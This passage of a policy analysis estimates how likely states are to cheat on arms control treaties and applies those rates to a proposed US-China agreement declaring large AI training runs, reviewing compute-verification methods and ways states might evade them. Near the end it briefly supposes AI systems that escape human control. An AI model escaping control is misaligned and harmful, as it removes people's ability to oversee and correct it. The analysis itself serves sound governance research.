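| 0.5% (NPT, capable parties) | 5% | 10% | 22% |
| 1.14% (Fuhrmann and Lupu) | 11% | 20% | 44% |
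| 1.5% (chemical convention, with Russia) | 14% | 26% | 53% |

Fuhrmann and Lupu's figure of 1.14 percent is an imperfect input for this calculation. It can count one long programme in many separate years, so treating it as the rate of new defections exaggerates the risk. But it also includes states that couldn't cheat, so it understates the risk for an agreement among states that all could. These errors may partly cancel out, and the figure falls between the lowest and highest rates in the table.

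The sum also assumes that the risk is the same every year, but the nuclear record suggests that it varies. According to Kaplow, the 1990s were the only decade of the nuclear age in which no state began a weapons programme, whereas in the 1970s several NPT members were working toward at least the option of a bomb. The risk can also jump after a specific change, such as the end of inspections under the INF Treaty. A 50-year average doesn't show these swings, and an agreement would face more than the average risk in a bad decade.

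The other assumption is that one party's decision does not affect another's. Kaplow's theory gives a good reason to doubt it. In this theory, each state complies only if it believes that compliance by others is above some minimum level. If it learns of enough cheating to change that belief, it cheats too, which may push the next state below its own minimum. The most capable states give up the most by complying, so they require the most compliance from others. When the UN Secretary-General asked governments in 1962 what it would take for them to renounce nuclear weapons, most of the 62 that replied said they would do so only if their neighbours did.

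This kind of dependence makes it less likely that any party defects, but more likely that all of them do. Suppose again that each of the five parties has an 11 percent chance of defecting within ten years. If they decide independently, there is a 44 percent chance that at least one defects, but only about one chance in 70,000 that all five do. If they always act together, the chance of any defection falls to 11 percent, but any defection is then a complete collapse. The truth must lie between these extremes. The first case matters more for an agreement that one cheat could ruin, and the second for an agreement that could survive a single cheat.

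### Correcting for cheating nobody found

These rates include only discovered defections. If 60 percent of defections are discovered, the true rate is the observed rate divided by 0.6, so an observed rate of 5 percent implies a true rate of about 8 percent. The same correction raises 1.14 percent a year to 1.9 percent, and the chance of at least one defector among five parties over ten years from 44 to 62 percent.

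Nobody knows the detection rate, but the detection lags offer some help. Thirteen cases have a usable lag: the six nuclear cases (including Romania), Libya's and Syria's chemical weapons, the three biological programmes, the Soviet radar and the Russian missile. The lags range from two to 20 years, with a median of seven. To estimate the rate from them, we assume that a defection is equally likely to begin at any time in an agreement's life and that future lags will resemble these 13.

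| Age of the agreement | Share of defections so far that have come to light |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 34% |
| 30 years | 73% |
| 50 years | 84% |

These shares are too high because they leave out defections that were never discovered, which have no lag to measure. If a quarter of all defections are never discovered, the shares fall to 25, 55 and 63 percent. The quarter is a guess, but it puts the older treaties near the 60 percent in the example. It also means that a clean record after ten years would be only weak evidence that everyone was complying.

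Some evidence supports a more generous figure where verification is strong. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) finds no known major failure in the strongest verification systems for nuclear treaties, which are the IAEA's inspections under the Additional Protocol, the arrangements under the INF, START and New START treaties, and the sensors that detect nuclear tests. These systems caught all of the few known attempts at serious violations they faced, while their weaker predecessors missed some. This is encouraging, but the perfect record is partly true by definition, because an attempt that nobody detected would not be counted.

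A detected violation may also stay out of the record if the government that discovered it keeps quiet. A paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) criticizes Washington for usually being reluctant to call out violations because it wants to protect negotiations. The case of the Russian missile and the red box fits that criticism. The record can also overstate violations, since some American accusations turned out to be wrong. Dividing by a detection rate would scale up those false accusations along with the real violations.

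A range of 40 to 80 percent therefore seems reasonable for the long-running treaties, with the higher end for those with intrusive inspections and the lower end for those with none. The next table applies this range to the share of capable parties, using only the cases without an asterisk.

| Observed share | If 80% detected | If 60% detected | If 40% detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological convention, 13% | 16% | 22% | 33% |
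| NPT, 22% | 27% | 36% | 54% |
| Chemical convention, 25% | 31% | 42% | 63% |

Correcting for undetected cheating can almost eliminate the difference between the biological and chemical conventions. The biological convention's raw defection rate is half that of the chemical one, although it has no inspectors. This would be expected if inspectors find cheating that would otherwise stay hidden. If the detection rate is 40 percent for the biological convention and 80 percent for the chemical one, the corrected defection rates are 33 and 31 percent.

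The arithmetic becomes unreliable when there are few parties. With Russia included, the chemical convention's 38 percent would become 94 percent at the low end, which would mean that nearly all eight stockpile states cheated. That is hard to believe, because inspectors closely watched them destroy their weapons. For a handful of states, it makes more sense to ask which of them could be hiding something than to divide by a general rate.

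### What high compliance proves

Scholars have argued since the 1990s about whether a good compliance record is evidence that treaties work. Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, made the best-known case for optimism, but they didn't base it on a compliance rate because they thought no such rate could exist for treaties in general. Calculating one would require deciding, for example, how much credit Iraq should get for respecting the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia while it invaded Iran and Kuwait. They considered it a starting assumption that states usually comply, as they did the rival claim that states comply only when it suits them, and they thought the first was more useful for improving compliance.

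Chayes and Chayes found it plausible, for several reasons, that states usually comply with their treaties. Governments have little time for decisions, so once a treaty is in force, officials follow it by default, and anyone who proposes to break it has to persuade the others. States also choose which treaties to sign and bargain over the terms, so a treaty usually fits their interests. When states fall short, Chayes and Chayes thought the cause was often vague wording, a lack of money or expertise, or the time that large changes take. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, only about half the members had fully reported their use of the chemicals it restricts. Most of the rest were developing countries that needed technical help to do so.

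They also argued that a treaty needs only an acceptable level of compliance. Drivers on American highways average perhaps ten miles an hour over the limit, and the police tolerate it. Security treaties require stricter compliance because the stakes are higher, but the United States still stayed in the ABM Treaty throughout the dispute over the Soviet radar.

This account fits the technical breaches in the five records well. Albania lost track of its chemical weapons, Russia and the United States destroyed theirs late, and many states never filed their declarations about biological laboratories. It does not fit the defections, because unclear treaty wording does not explain why a state would disguise a germ-weapons factory as a drug company.

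Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was generally high but argued that states rarely negotiate treaties they expect to break. A school orchestra that plays only easy pieces will make few mistakes, but that doesn't show that rehearsals are a waste of time. If most treaties ask states for little more than they would have done anyway, we cannot infer from high compliance how they would behave under a demanding one. Downs and his co-authors define a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would otherwise have done.

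They illustrated the argument with a model of two countries that each charge tariffs of 100 percent and agree to lower them. Each country gains if both comply, but gains more in the short run if it cheats while the other complies. As the agreed cut gets bigger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal. The only deterrent is the threat that the other country will abandon the deal in response. With the numbers they chose, threatening to abandon it for two periods is enough to support a 5 percent cut, but even threatening to abandon it permanently cannot support a cut of more than about 37 percent. The exact figures don't apply to weapons, but the pattern should carry over to any agreement in which each side would like to cheat while the other complies.

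Their arms control examples are SALT I, which left each side free to improve its missiles, and SALT II, which would have allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70 percent. Their example of a demanding treaty with poor compliance is the Washington Naval Treaty. Two American aircraft carriers weighed about 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, a Japanese cruiser exceeded its declared weight by a fifth, and the United States failed to detect most of Japan's violations. The battleship *Yamato*, which they also cite, does not belong among these examples because Japan began building it only after the treaties had lapsed.

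The five records mostly support Downs and colleagues. The first SALT agreement and the Moscow Treaty required little and have clean records. Of the agreements that required a lot from at least some parties, only START has no probable defection. Downs and colleagues were unsure how to interpret START, because the Soviet government that negotiated it had changed so much that nobody could say what it would have built without a treaty. But Russia kept to START until 2009, long after the thaw of those years had ended, so a demanding treaty can survive if the parties still want it and can check on each other.

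Still, most of the capable parties kept even the demanding nuclear and chemical treaties, as far as anyone knows. Some would have done so without a treaty, but Fuhrmann and Lupu's results suggest that the NPT restrained others. Kaplow expects a good record to encourage further compliance mainly where verification is strong, because without it, a clean record might only mean that cheating is hard to detect.

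Compliance research has since become much more quantitative, as Simmons notes in a review of the field, but especially on human rights, where there are far more data. Hoffman and colleagues (2022) looked beyond compliance to whether treaties achieve their purpose. According to *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access*, a commentary on vaccine sharing, they found that treaties had often fallen short of their intended results, except in trade and finance, and that adding enforcement was the main way negotiators could improve them. This supports Downs and colleagues on enforcement, although a finding about treaties of every kind is only indirect evidence about weapons treaties.

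Achieving a treaty's purpose is also different from keeping its rules. Chayes and Chayes mention that members of the whaling convention complied fully with its quotas, but the whale population collapsed because the quotas were too high.

### The agreements nobody signed

Compliance rates also leave out every agreement that states considered and rejected. Rivals could save a great deal of money by agreeing not to race, yet they make few arms control agreements. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is because inspectors who can see enough to catch a cheat may also see enough to help defeat the country they are inspecting. They find the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a state could always prove its good faith by letting inspectors go anywhere.

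They set this out in a model with one state that might arm and another that watches it. Suppose first that the watcher has only its own spies and satellites. The state tempted to arm will keep the deal if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*

Here *k* is the cost of trying to arm, and λ is the chance that one period's effort succeeds. *G* is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapon than if its rival caught and punished it. *S* is what the two sides save by avoiding a conflict or an arms race, τ is the chance that the watcher notices an effort that has not yet succeeded, and δ discounts the future. The left-hand side is what the cheat stands to lose, either when the weapon appears or when the watcher spots the work in progress, and the right-hand side is the temptation to cheat. A faster and more decisive weapon requires a higher τ.

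If spies and satellites don't reveal enough, the state can raise τ by admitting inspectors. But more openness also improves the other side's prospects in a war. An agreement therefore needs enough openness to deter cheating, but no more than the inspected state can safely allow. If deterring cheating takes more openness than is safe, no agreement is possible, even though both sides would gain from one. The model predicts that agreement will be hardest to reach on weapons that are small, quick to make or hard to tell from civilian goods, and for states that keep many other secrets in the same places.

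Coe and Vaynman test this on three arms races that account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. In the most striking case, Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors because it believed the United States would use what they learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain feared that inspections would expose its military weaknesses, while France would not accept limits without inspections. The powers therefore limited only large warships, which spies could count.

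The cases are persuasive evidence of why some agreements are never made, but the naval case does not show that spying was enough to monitor compliance. The powers believed they could monitor one another's ships, and Downs and colleagues' account of the Japanese violations suggests they were wrong. States may sometimes sign agreements because they overestimate how well they can monitor one another.

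If Coe and Vaynman are right, the existing treaties are unusually easy cases. They cover weapons that states could let others inspect without revealing too much, or that states did not badly want. The defection rate for these treaties would underestimate defection in a harder case, unless the parties first solved that inspection problem.

The timing of agreements supports the same conclusion. *Adversarial Conventional Arms Control in Europe* (Lippert 2025) covers 37 agreements since 1918 that limited conventional forces. States concluded 29 of them in periods when Lippert's appendix rates the outlook in Europe as optimistic, though such periods make up only about a third of the years. Lippert judges about half of the 37 successful and a third complete failures, but the accompanying table lists only ten failures, or 27 percent. These figures don't measure compliance, because the list includes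 peace terms imposed on defeated countries and counts the 2008 ceasefire plan for Georgia as a success, although Russia has kept troops there without Georgia's consent.

The broadest dataset, from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, covers 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) sorted them by oversight and found that nearly 40 percent had none. States concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. A companion analysis (Alva Myrdal Centre, 2026) found that 95 percent of bilateral treaties relied on the parties' own inspectors, while 47 percent of multilateral treaties used inspectors from an international institution.

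Both analyses came out of a two-day research event, so their categories are probably rough. They also measure what the agreements provided for, not whether anyone complied. Nobody appears to have coded compliance across all 128 agreements, which would be the most useful next step toward a better base rate.

### What goes with defection

Most people would expect weak verification to make violations more likely, and the Soviet germ programme, the Russian missile and all but one of the secret nuclear programmes fit that expectation. But Libya and Syria both hid chemical weapons while inspectors were in the country.

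Verification scores alone do not predict who cheats. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored verification in 31 agreements from the Uppsala data on a scale from 0 to 100, based on factors such as how far inspectors could go and whether a party could refuse them.

| Agreement | Verification score | Record |
|---|---|---|
| START | 59 | No declared violation |
| New START | 57 | Russia halted inspections |
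| INF Treaty | 54 | Russian missile* |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 19 | At least three defectors |
| Antarctic Treaty | 17 | Apparently kept |
| Seabed Treaty | 14 | Apparently kept |

The two treaties with the lowest verification scores appear to have been violated no more often than the one with the highest, most likely because hardly any state wanted to put weapons on the seabed or in Antarctica. Verification seems to matter only where states are tempted to cheat. The INF score also describes the treaty as designed, but inspections had ended seven years before Russia tested its missile.

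Hostility is less consistently linked to broken agreements than people tend to assume. Iraq, Iran, North Korea and Syria all had dangerous enemies when they cheated, and Russia stopped the New START inspections in the first year of its full-scale war in Ukraine. But the Soviet Union expanded its germ-weapons programme in the early 1970s, when its relations with the United States were unusually good and the two countries were signing treaties.

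High stakes are the hardest of the three features to measure separately, because states with the most at stake also tend to have hostile neighbours and reasons to keep inspectors out. Most of the nuclear defectors had very high stakes, since they believed that a bomb would protect them from invasion or overthrow. Yet Japan and West Germany also faced powerful enemies and did not cheat, perhaps because the United States had promised to defend them.

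Eleven settled defections from seven states are too few for any statistical method to reliably separate the possible explanations for cheating. The claim that cheating follows when inspections end is based mainly on one missile. The claim that a great power will cheat on a large scale when nobody is checking is based on one germ-weapons programme. The evidence that hostility led to cheating comes mostly from four governments in the Middle East and North Korea.

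## What defection rate to assume for an AI agreement

The chance that a state breaks an AI agreement depends on what the agreement forbids. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a fairly simple agreement between the United States and China. Each country would declare in advance any training run that uses more than a set amount of computation, and would let monitors check it. A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model.

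### Daley's agreement and the current talks

AI developers, cloud companies and operators of large computing clusters would have to keep tamper-evident records of how they used their chips. A technical body run by both countries would compare these records with chip inventories, and could ask for access to a site if the numbers did not match. The two governments would agree beforehand on which breaches are serious and what the consequences would be.

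Secretly training a model above the threshold would be a defection. Declaring a training run a week late would usually be a technical breach, and leaving the agreement after proper notice would be an exit.

The agreement would give each country some warning of what the other was doing, but it would not stop either from building more powerful AI. That makes it easier to accept than a cap, but less protective, because a warning reduces risk only if somebody acts on it.

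The 2026 talks between the two governments did not come close to this. In September they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026). They also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026) and to hold a new dialogue on its risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

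Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi, meeting in Shenzhen that month, agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither side has explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump also rejected global regulation of AI that week, while Xi called for cooperation on safety. These announcements do not oblige either country to declare a training run.

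### Which past agreements to start from

Four of the five groups of agreements have an annual defection rate for capable parties. The table applies each rate to two parties over ten years. The last column includes disputed cases and assumes that 60 percent of defections come to light.

| Reference class | Settled cases only | With disputed cases | Corrected for undetected cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
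| Biological Weapons Convention | 6% | 11% | 18% |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 10% | 15% | 24% |
| Six treaties between Washington and Moscow | 10% | 25% | 38% |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 18% | 26% | 40% |

The treaties between Washington and Moscow are the best starting point, since they also bound two capable rivals. Wan and colleagues think these treaties had strong verification because both sides were equally able and eager to demand it. The comparison with AI is weaker here. China has only about an eighth of the world's AI computing power, according to the estimates used to measure chip smuggling, so it might see less reason to open its data centres to a country that is ahead.

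The biological convention resembles an AI agreement more closely in its technology, since the same laboratory can serve medicine or war. Its defection rate is the lowest in the table, but nobody inspected for violations. All five permanent members of the Security Council are parties. The Soviet Union cheated on a large scale, and the United States believes that China cheated too. That makes one or two defectors out of five, or 20 to 40 percent, though over several decades rather than ten years.

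The chemical convention is a useful check on the assumed defection rate because it covers a large civilian industry and has professional inspectors. Most of the nuclear treaty's parties that could have built nuclear weapons were middle-sized countries giving up a weapon that the great powers kept. Export controls don't provide a usable defection rate, but they show how many chips can end up in places inspectors wouldn't think to check.

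One could also build a reference class from the conduct of the United States and China alone. The United States has not been shown to have defected from its treaties with Moscow, but it left three arms control agreements in 18 years. China has joined few agreements that limited its own forces, and it probably broke its promise not to sell missiles to Pakistan. These facts are relevant but too few to yield a rate.

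A reasonable prior is therefore a defection rate of 25 percent over ten years, or 38 percent after correcting for undetected cheating. Both figures come from agreements on older weapons, so they still need adjusting for how AI differs.

### Chips, copies and the value of a secret lead

A large training run should be harder to hide than a germ-weapons laboratory. Training the most advanced models takes thousands of specialized chips, which few companies can make and which need a great deal of electricity, cooling and fast connections. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, see AI instead as a digital technology that advances in small laboratories and computing clusters. That is true of many new methods and small models, but the agreement covers only the largest runs, which still need a lot of hardware.

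Fujimoto and Benz have a stronger objection about measurement. Arms inspectors could often settle a question with an instrument. Under the INF Treaty, for example, they used a neutron detector to tell a banned missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. No instrument can examine an AI model and show whether it will be dangerous. Daley's agreement avoids this problem by measuring computation, which is physical and countable but only loosely related to danger.

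The relationship between training computation and performance is also likely to weaken. Better algorithms let developers get the same performance from less computation, so a training run below the threshold could eventually produce a model that the threshold was meant to catch. Developers can also improve some models without a new training run by giving them more computing time to work on each problem. A party that exploited either method would make the agreement less useful, but it would not be defecting because it would not have broken any rule.

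AI also differs from older weapons in ways that make defection more tempting or more harmful. Inspectors can watch workers cut up a missile or a centrifuge, but a trained model is a file, and its owner can copy it to other computers before inspectors arrive. Daley writes that a system that detects a forbidden training run only after the copying provides "information, not a warning". The Soviet Union could undo its violation at Krasnoyarsk by tearing down the radar, but nobody could be sure that a government had deleted every copy of a forbidden model.

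Detection would also have to be much faster than it has been. The median lag for past defections was seven years, and the shortest was about two. A large training run takes months. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari estimate in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, so a violation hidden for seven years would span between three and fourteen generations of the technology. Inspection rules would also need constant revision, whereas the procedures the chemical convention adopted in 1997 still largely work.

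How much a country could gain by cheating may matter most. Daley thinks mutual warning appeals to both countries only if neither expects a small lead in AI to become a lasting monopoly. If a lead could grow into permanent dominance, the leading country would have little reason to let its rival monitor it. Coe and Vaynman's model implies that deterring either country from cheating would then also require a higher chance of detection.

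It is somewhat reassuring that both countries would have to choose to sign. Governments that expected to win everything by racing in secret would probably refuse, so those that signed would tend to be less tempted to cheat than average. But they could change their minds, as Moscow did about the INF Treaty. A government might sign when a six-month lead looked harmless, then see evidence two years later that such a lead could be decisive.

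### The "dead zone" for arms control

Almost every technology has both military and civilian uses, so dual use alone does not explain why states have managed to limit some weapons and not others. *Dual Use Deception*, a 2023 article by Vaynman and Volpe, explains the difference by two features of the technology. The first is how easily outsiders can distinguish military from civilian use, which determines how much monitoring an agreement needs. The second is how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology, which determines how many unrelated secrets an inspector might see.

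| | Military use is easy to distinguish | Military use is hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | Best prospects: long-range missiles since 1970 | Possible with intrusive inspections: nuclear technology |
| Many uses | Possible with spying or restricted inspections: warships, aircraft | "Dead zone": cyber weapons, satellites since 1970, drones since 2006 |

Anti-satellite weapons are their clearest example of the dead zone. In the 1960s it was fairly easy to tell what a satellite was for. By the late 1970s the same spacecraft could dock with a satellite to repair it or to destroy it, and armies and businesses depended on satellites for many purposes. The United States and the Soviet Union tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban these weapons. American officials said they could not verify a ban without inspections, which would reveal too much. Yet in the same period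 the two countries accepted very intrusive inspections of their missiles.

Missiles had moved in the opposite direction. In 1964 military rockets and space rockets used the same boosters and launch pads, which is partly why a proposal to freeze missile numbers failed. Within a few years military rockets were going into underground silos, where satellites could identify them. A technology's place in the table can therefore change, and engineers might be able to move AI to a better one.

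Vaynman and Volpe tested the theory on 24 technologies, counting some more than once because the technologies changed over time. They judged that 23 of the 29 cases strongly supported it. That count is somewhat generous because it includes motor vehicles, which states have never limited by treaty but which hardly anyone has wanted to ban. Failed negotiations, such as the anti-satellite talks, are better evidence.

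They place AI firmly in the dead zone and expect attempts to limit it to fail. They suggest that states restrict harmful behaviour instead of capabilities, since outsiders can see what a state does with AI more easily than what it has. They acknowledge that others could then respond only after the damage is done. That may be tolerable for an attack on one satellite, but much less so for a catastrophe.

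Their conclusion about AI is too strong for Daley's agreement. They have in mind a ban on military AI, which would require inspectors to tell military systems from civilian ones. A computation threshold applies to both, so inspectors would instead need to tell a large training run from the other work that the same chips do. That is still hard, but it at least concerns something physical. Inspections could still expose secrets, because one cluster may serve scientists, businesses, spies and soldiers, and records of its use could reveal how fast a country can mobilize its computing power and where the bottlenecks are.

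The theory concerns whether states reach agreements, not whether they break them, but it still has an implication for the defection rate. The only agreement in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which states were able to conclude because they left out verification. If the United States and China also left verification out of an AI agreement to protect their secrets, the Soviet germ-weapons programme would be a better guide than START to whether they would comply.

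### What monitors could check, and what nobody has built

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide verification into two tasks: confirming that declared computing was what the country said it was, and making sure that there is no large-scale undeclared computing at known or hidden data centres. They propose six methods, each of which could in principle do both tasks if fully developed.

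| Method | How it would work | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Chips keep a protected log of what they run | Needs more secure designs, and older chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices record data passing between chips and compare it with declared work | Needs suitable taps and software, and perhaps redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Monitors compare a site's activity with its declarations and rerun samples | Needs computers that both sides trust, and ways to spot faked code |
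| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Depends on how many people know, and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Monitors question staff | Depends on whether staff can lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Uncertain, and hard to prove to others |

The last three could start with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Many of the devices do not exist yet or have not faced serious attempts to defeat them.

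Insiders have exposed several past violations, including Biopreparat and the Toshiba sale, so methods that rely on staff are more than a stopgap. But even Biopreparat, a huge Soviet programme, ran for years before a senior insider defected. A secret training run would need far fewer people and would be over in months.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful about simple inspections. Inspectors could immediately start counting chips in data centres and installing cameras to check that none leave. Scher and Thiergart would track chips rather than search for hidden data centres, because so few companies make the chips and several sites can work together on one training run. Combining sites also means that monitors would have more places to watch. If sites with only 5,000 chips each could combine, a violator might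 spread a forbidden run across many sites that nobody had thought worth watching. The chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 would fill more than 130 such sites, by the central estimate.

They also describe a cheap restriction that could help and would need only small changes to existing technology. A group of, say, 128 chips could have fast internal connections but a very slow connection to the outside. It could still answer users' questions, which requires transferring little data, but could not efficiently join a larger training run, which requires transferring a lot. In November 2024, however, they judged that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed would take years of research. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten methods and describes possible ways to evade each.

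The central difficulty was still unresolved nearly two years later. Daley wrote in August 2026 that researchers had shown how to limit what monitoring reveals in six narrow tasks, but that nobody knew whether this would work across a whole system against a hostile state.

Better technology might not settle the matter. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Neither number came from a scientific calculation. The talks failed, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, which were the ones that needed inspections. Daley expects a similar but faster cycle for AI. A country that fears spying will restrict what monitors see, which leaves doubt about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the other country will use that doubt to demand more access, which will increase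 the fear of spying.

The nuclear record also offers a more encouraging precedent. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, points out that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones. The United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's medium-range missiles before they allowed inspections of long-range ones, and they told each other where their nuclear bases were. An AI agreement could likewise begin with counting chips and add technical monitoring later. The danger is in the early years, while verification is still weak. Baker notes that weak verification lets cheats escape and also gives an honest state a reason to cheat first, in case its rival is already cheating.

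Good inspectors could also be hard to recruit. Inspectors at the nuclear and chemical agencies earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They also make the useful proposal that unusual computing activity should automatically trigger an inspection. No party to the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection, so an AI agreement should not depend on one government's willingness to accuse another.

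### Settling on a figure

In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) looked for lessons in five cases of alleged non-compliance: Iran's nuclear programme, Russia's halt to New START inspections, Syria's chemical weapons, Russia's obstruction of the Wassenaar Arrangement and the Soviet germ-weapons programme. They conclude that AI agreements need strong verification, and that inspectors who depend on the Security Council for enforcement may find it deadlocked. They think a treaty between two countries can avoid this, but that outside events can easily break it. For example, when Putin suspended New START, he cited Western support for Ukraine rather than a dispute about nuclear weapons.

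These lessons are sensible, but we cannot estimate a defection rate from them, because Wasil and colleagues picked one troubled case from each agreement and did not count the parties that complied. They also blame the Soviet programme mostly on the lack of verification, but the Soviet Union might not have joined a treaty that required inspections. The New START case is the most relevant for the United States and China, because they could fall out over many things besides AI.

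Ankit Panda, a nuclear policy analyst, warns in an essay written with James McKeon against adding up the dangers and assuming that China or the United States is bound to cheat. Panda (2026) observes in *Trust, but P(verify)* that the more consequential a technology is, the harder governments find it to set aside worst cases. American planners, for example, never stopped fearing a Soviet first strike. In his view, good verification requires governments to resist planning around the worst case. He also thinks the main obstacles to strong nuclear verification were political rather than technical, and expects the same of AI.

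The warning against assuming the worst is sound, because doing so isn't cautious when it causes harm, as Moscow's mistaken belief in a secret American germ-weapons programme did. But the calculation should still include a worst case that could kill very many people, with its probability and its consequences estimated separately.

A reasonable estimate is somewhat higher than 38 percent, in the mid-40s. The visibility of chips and the fact that both countries chose to sign are reasons to lower the estimate. The value of a secret lead, the state of verification and the poor relations between the two countries are reasons to raise it, and these seem somewhat stronger at present. A figure of 44 percent can serve as the central value. It matches the earlier calculation for five parties at Fuhrmann and Lupu's rate, but here it is based on a judgment about two parties.

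A defection rate of 10 percent would be defensible if monitoring has been tested and a decisive lead is unlikely, since that is the rate for settled cases between Washington and Moscow. The rate could be 80 percent if there is almost no monitoring and a large gain from defecting. No reference class has a rate that high over ten years, so the 80 percent figure serves to test how the agreement would fare if AI proved much worse than earlier weapons.

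### How much risk the agreement would remove

A 44 percent chance of defection does not mean that the agreement loses 44 percent of its value, because some of the benefit may survive. A simple formula takes account of this:

risk removed = *p* × *r* × [(1 − *d*) + *d* × *k*]

Here *p* is the risk of catastrophe without an agreement, and *r* is the share of that risk the agreement would remove if everyone complied. *d* is the chance of a serious defection, and *k* is the share of the benefit that remains after one. The first term in the square brackets covers the case where both countries comply, and the second covers the case where one defects.

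If *p* is 10 percent and *r* is 0.6, full compliance would remove 6 percentage points of risk. All the inputs in the table are illustrative rather than measured.

| Chance of defection (*d*) | Benefit that survives (*k*) | Calculation | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.3 | 6 × (0.90 + 0.03) | 5.6 points |
| 0.44 | 0.3 | 6 × (0.56 + 0.132) | 4.2 points |
| 0.80 | 0.3 | 6 × (0.20 + 0.24) | 2.6 points |
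| 0.44 | −0.5 | 6 × (0.56 − 0.22) | 2.0 points |

With an 80 percent chance of defection, the agreement still removes more than a quarter of the original risk if *k* is 0.3. Changing *k* from 0.3 to −0.5 at the central defection rate lowers the agreement's benefit by about 2.1 points, while raising the defection rate *d* from 0.10 to 0.44 lowers it by 1.4. What happens after a defection can therefore matter more than which treaties are used to estimate the defection rate.

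Past agreements give a rough idea of how *k* can vary. Much of the chemical convention's benefit survived Russia's probable cheating, but very little of the biological convention's benefit survived the Soviet programme, at least as far as Soviet weapons were concerned. For an AI agreement, *k* would depend heavily on how early a violation was detected. If monitors caught a forbidden training run in its second week, the other country could respond before the model was finished. If they found out a year after the developers had finished and copied the model, much less of the agreement's benefit could be preserved. Good verification would therefore raise *k* as well as lower *d*.

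When *k* is negative, a defection leaves the world in more danger than if nobody had signed. Baker and colleagues describe how this could begin. Suppose a certain kind of AI system would escape human control, or help terrorists get weapons of mass destruction, unless its developers took great care. If only one of two countries takes that care, the danger from the other remains, and the careful country has fallen behind.

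That alone would bring *k* close to zero. It would fall below zero if the agreement also made the cheat's project more dangerous than it would have been in an open race. For instance, a secret project cannot easily ask outside experts to test its model. The honest country might also have relaxed its defences because it trusted the agreement, or might abandon its precautions in a rush to catch up once it discovered the cheating.

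If *k* is −0.5, the agreement does more harm than good once the chance of defection passes 67 percent. At 80 percent, it would add 1.2 points of risk. This outcome is more likely under a strict cap on AI development than under Daley's agreement, which never requires the honest country to stop building and so leaves it with less catching up to do. But a duty to declare training runs would probably also remove less risk if every country complied, and 0.6 is a generous value of *r* for it. If *r* were 0.3, every figure in the table would be half as large.

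The formula leaves out lawful withdrawal, which ended two of the six treaties between Washington and Moscow. An open withdrawal might preserve more of the benefit than a secret defection would, but an agreement that both countries kept for three years and then abandoned would not provide ten years of protection.

### Whether history offers a valid base rate

Some specialists doubt that older weapons are a useful guide to AI. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are steering AI policy off course. The podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) considers what eight decades of nuclear governance can and cannot teach about a technology as different as AI, and argues that governing AI at home is more urgent than international frameworks. Fujimoto and Benz use the nuclear analogy but admit that no historical comparison fits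 AI perfectly. They note that private companies lead AI development, whereas governments built the bomb, and that AI advances much faster.

Companies would have to keep many of the promises that governments make in Daley's agreement, and this is a serious difference. The Toshiba affair shows that a company can defeat an agreement even when its government is honest, and a treaty defection rate does not include such cases. The objection is strongest on motive. No earlier agreement required a state to give up secrecy about something it thought might bring permanent dominance, so the record may be a poor guide to how states would behave under that temptation.

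The record is more useful on other questions, because inspectors still have to look for hidden sites, governments still worry about spies, and officials still hesitate to accuse a rival. Daley makes a similar distinction, using arms control for methods of studying verification without assuming that the strategic situation is the same. The past agreements also cover much more than nuclear weapons, so a flaw in the nuclear analogy does not rule them all out.

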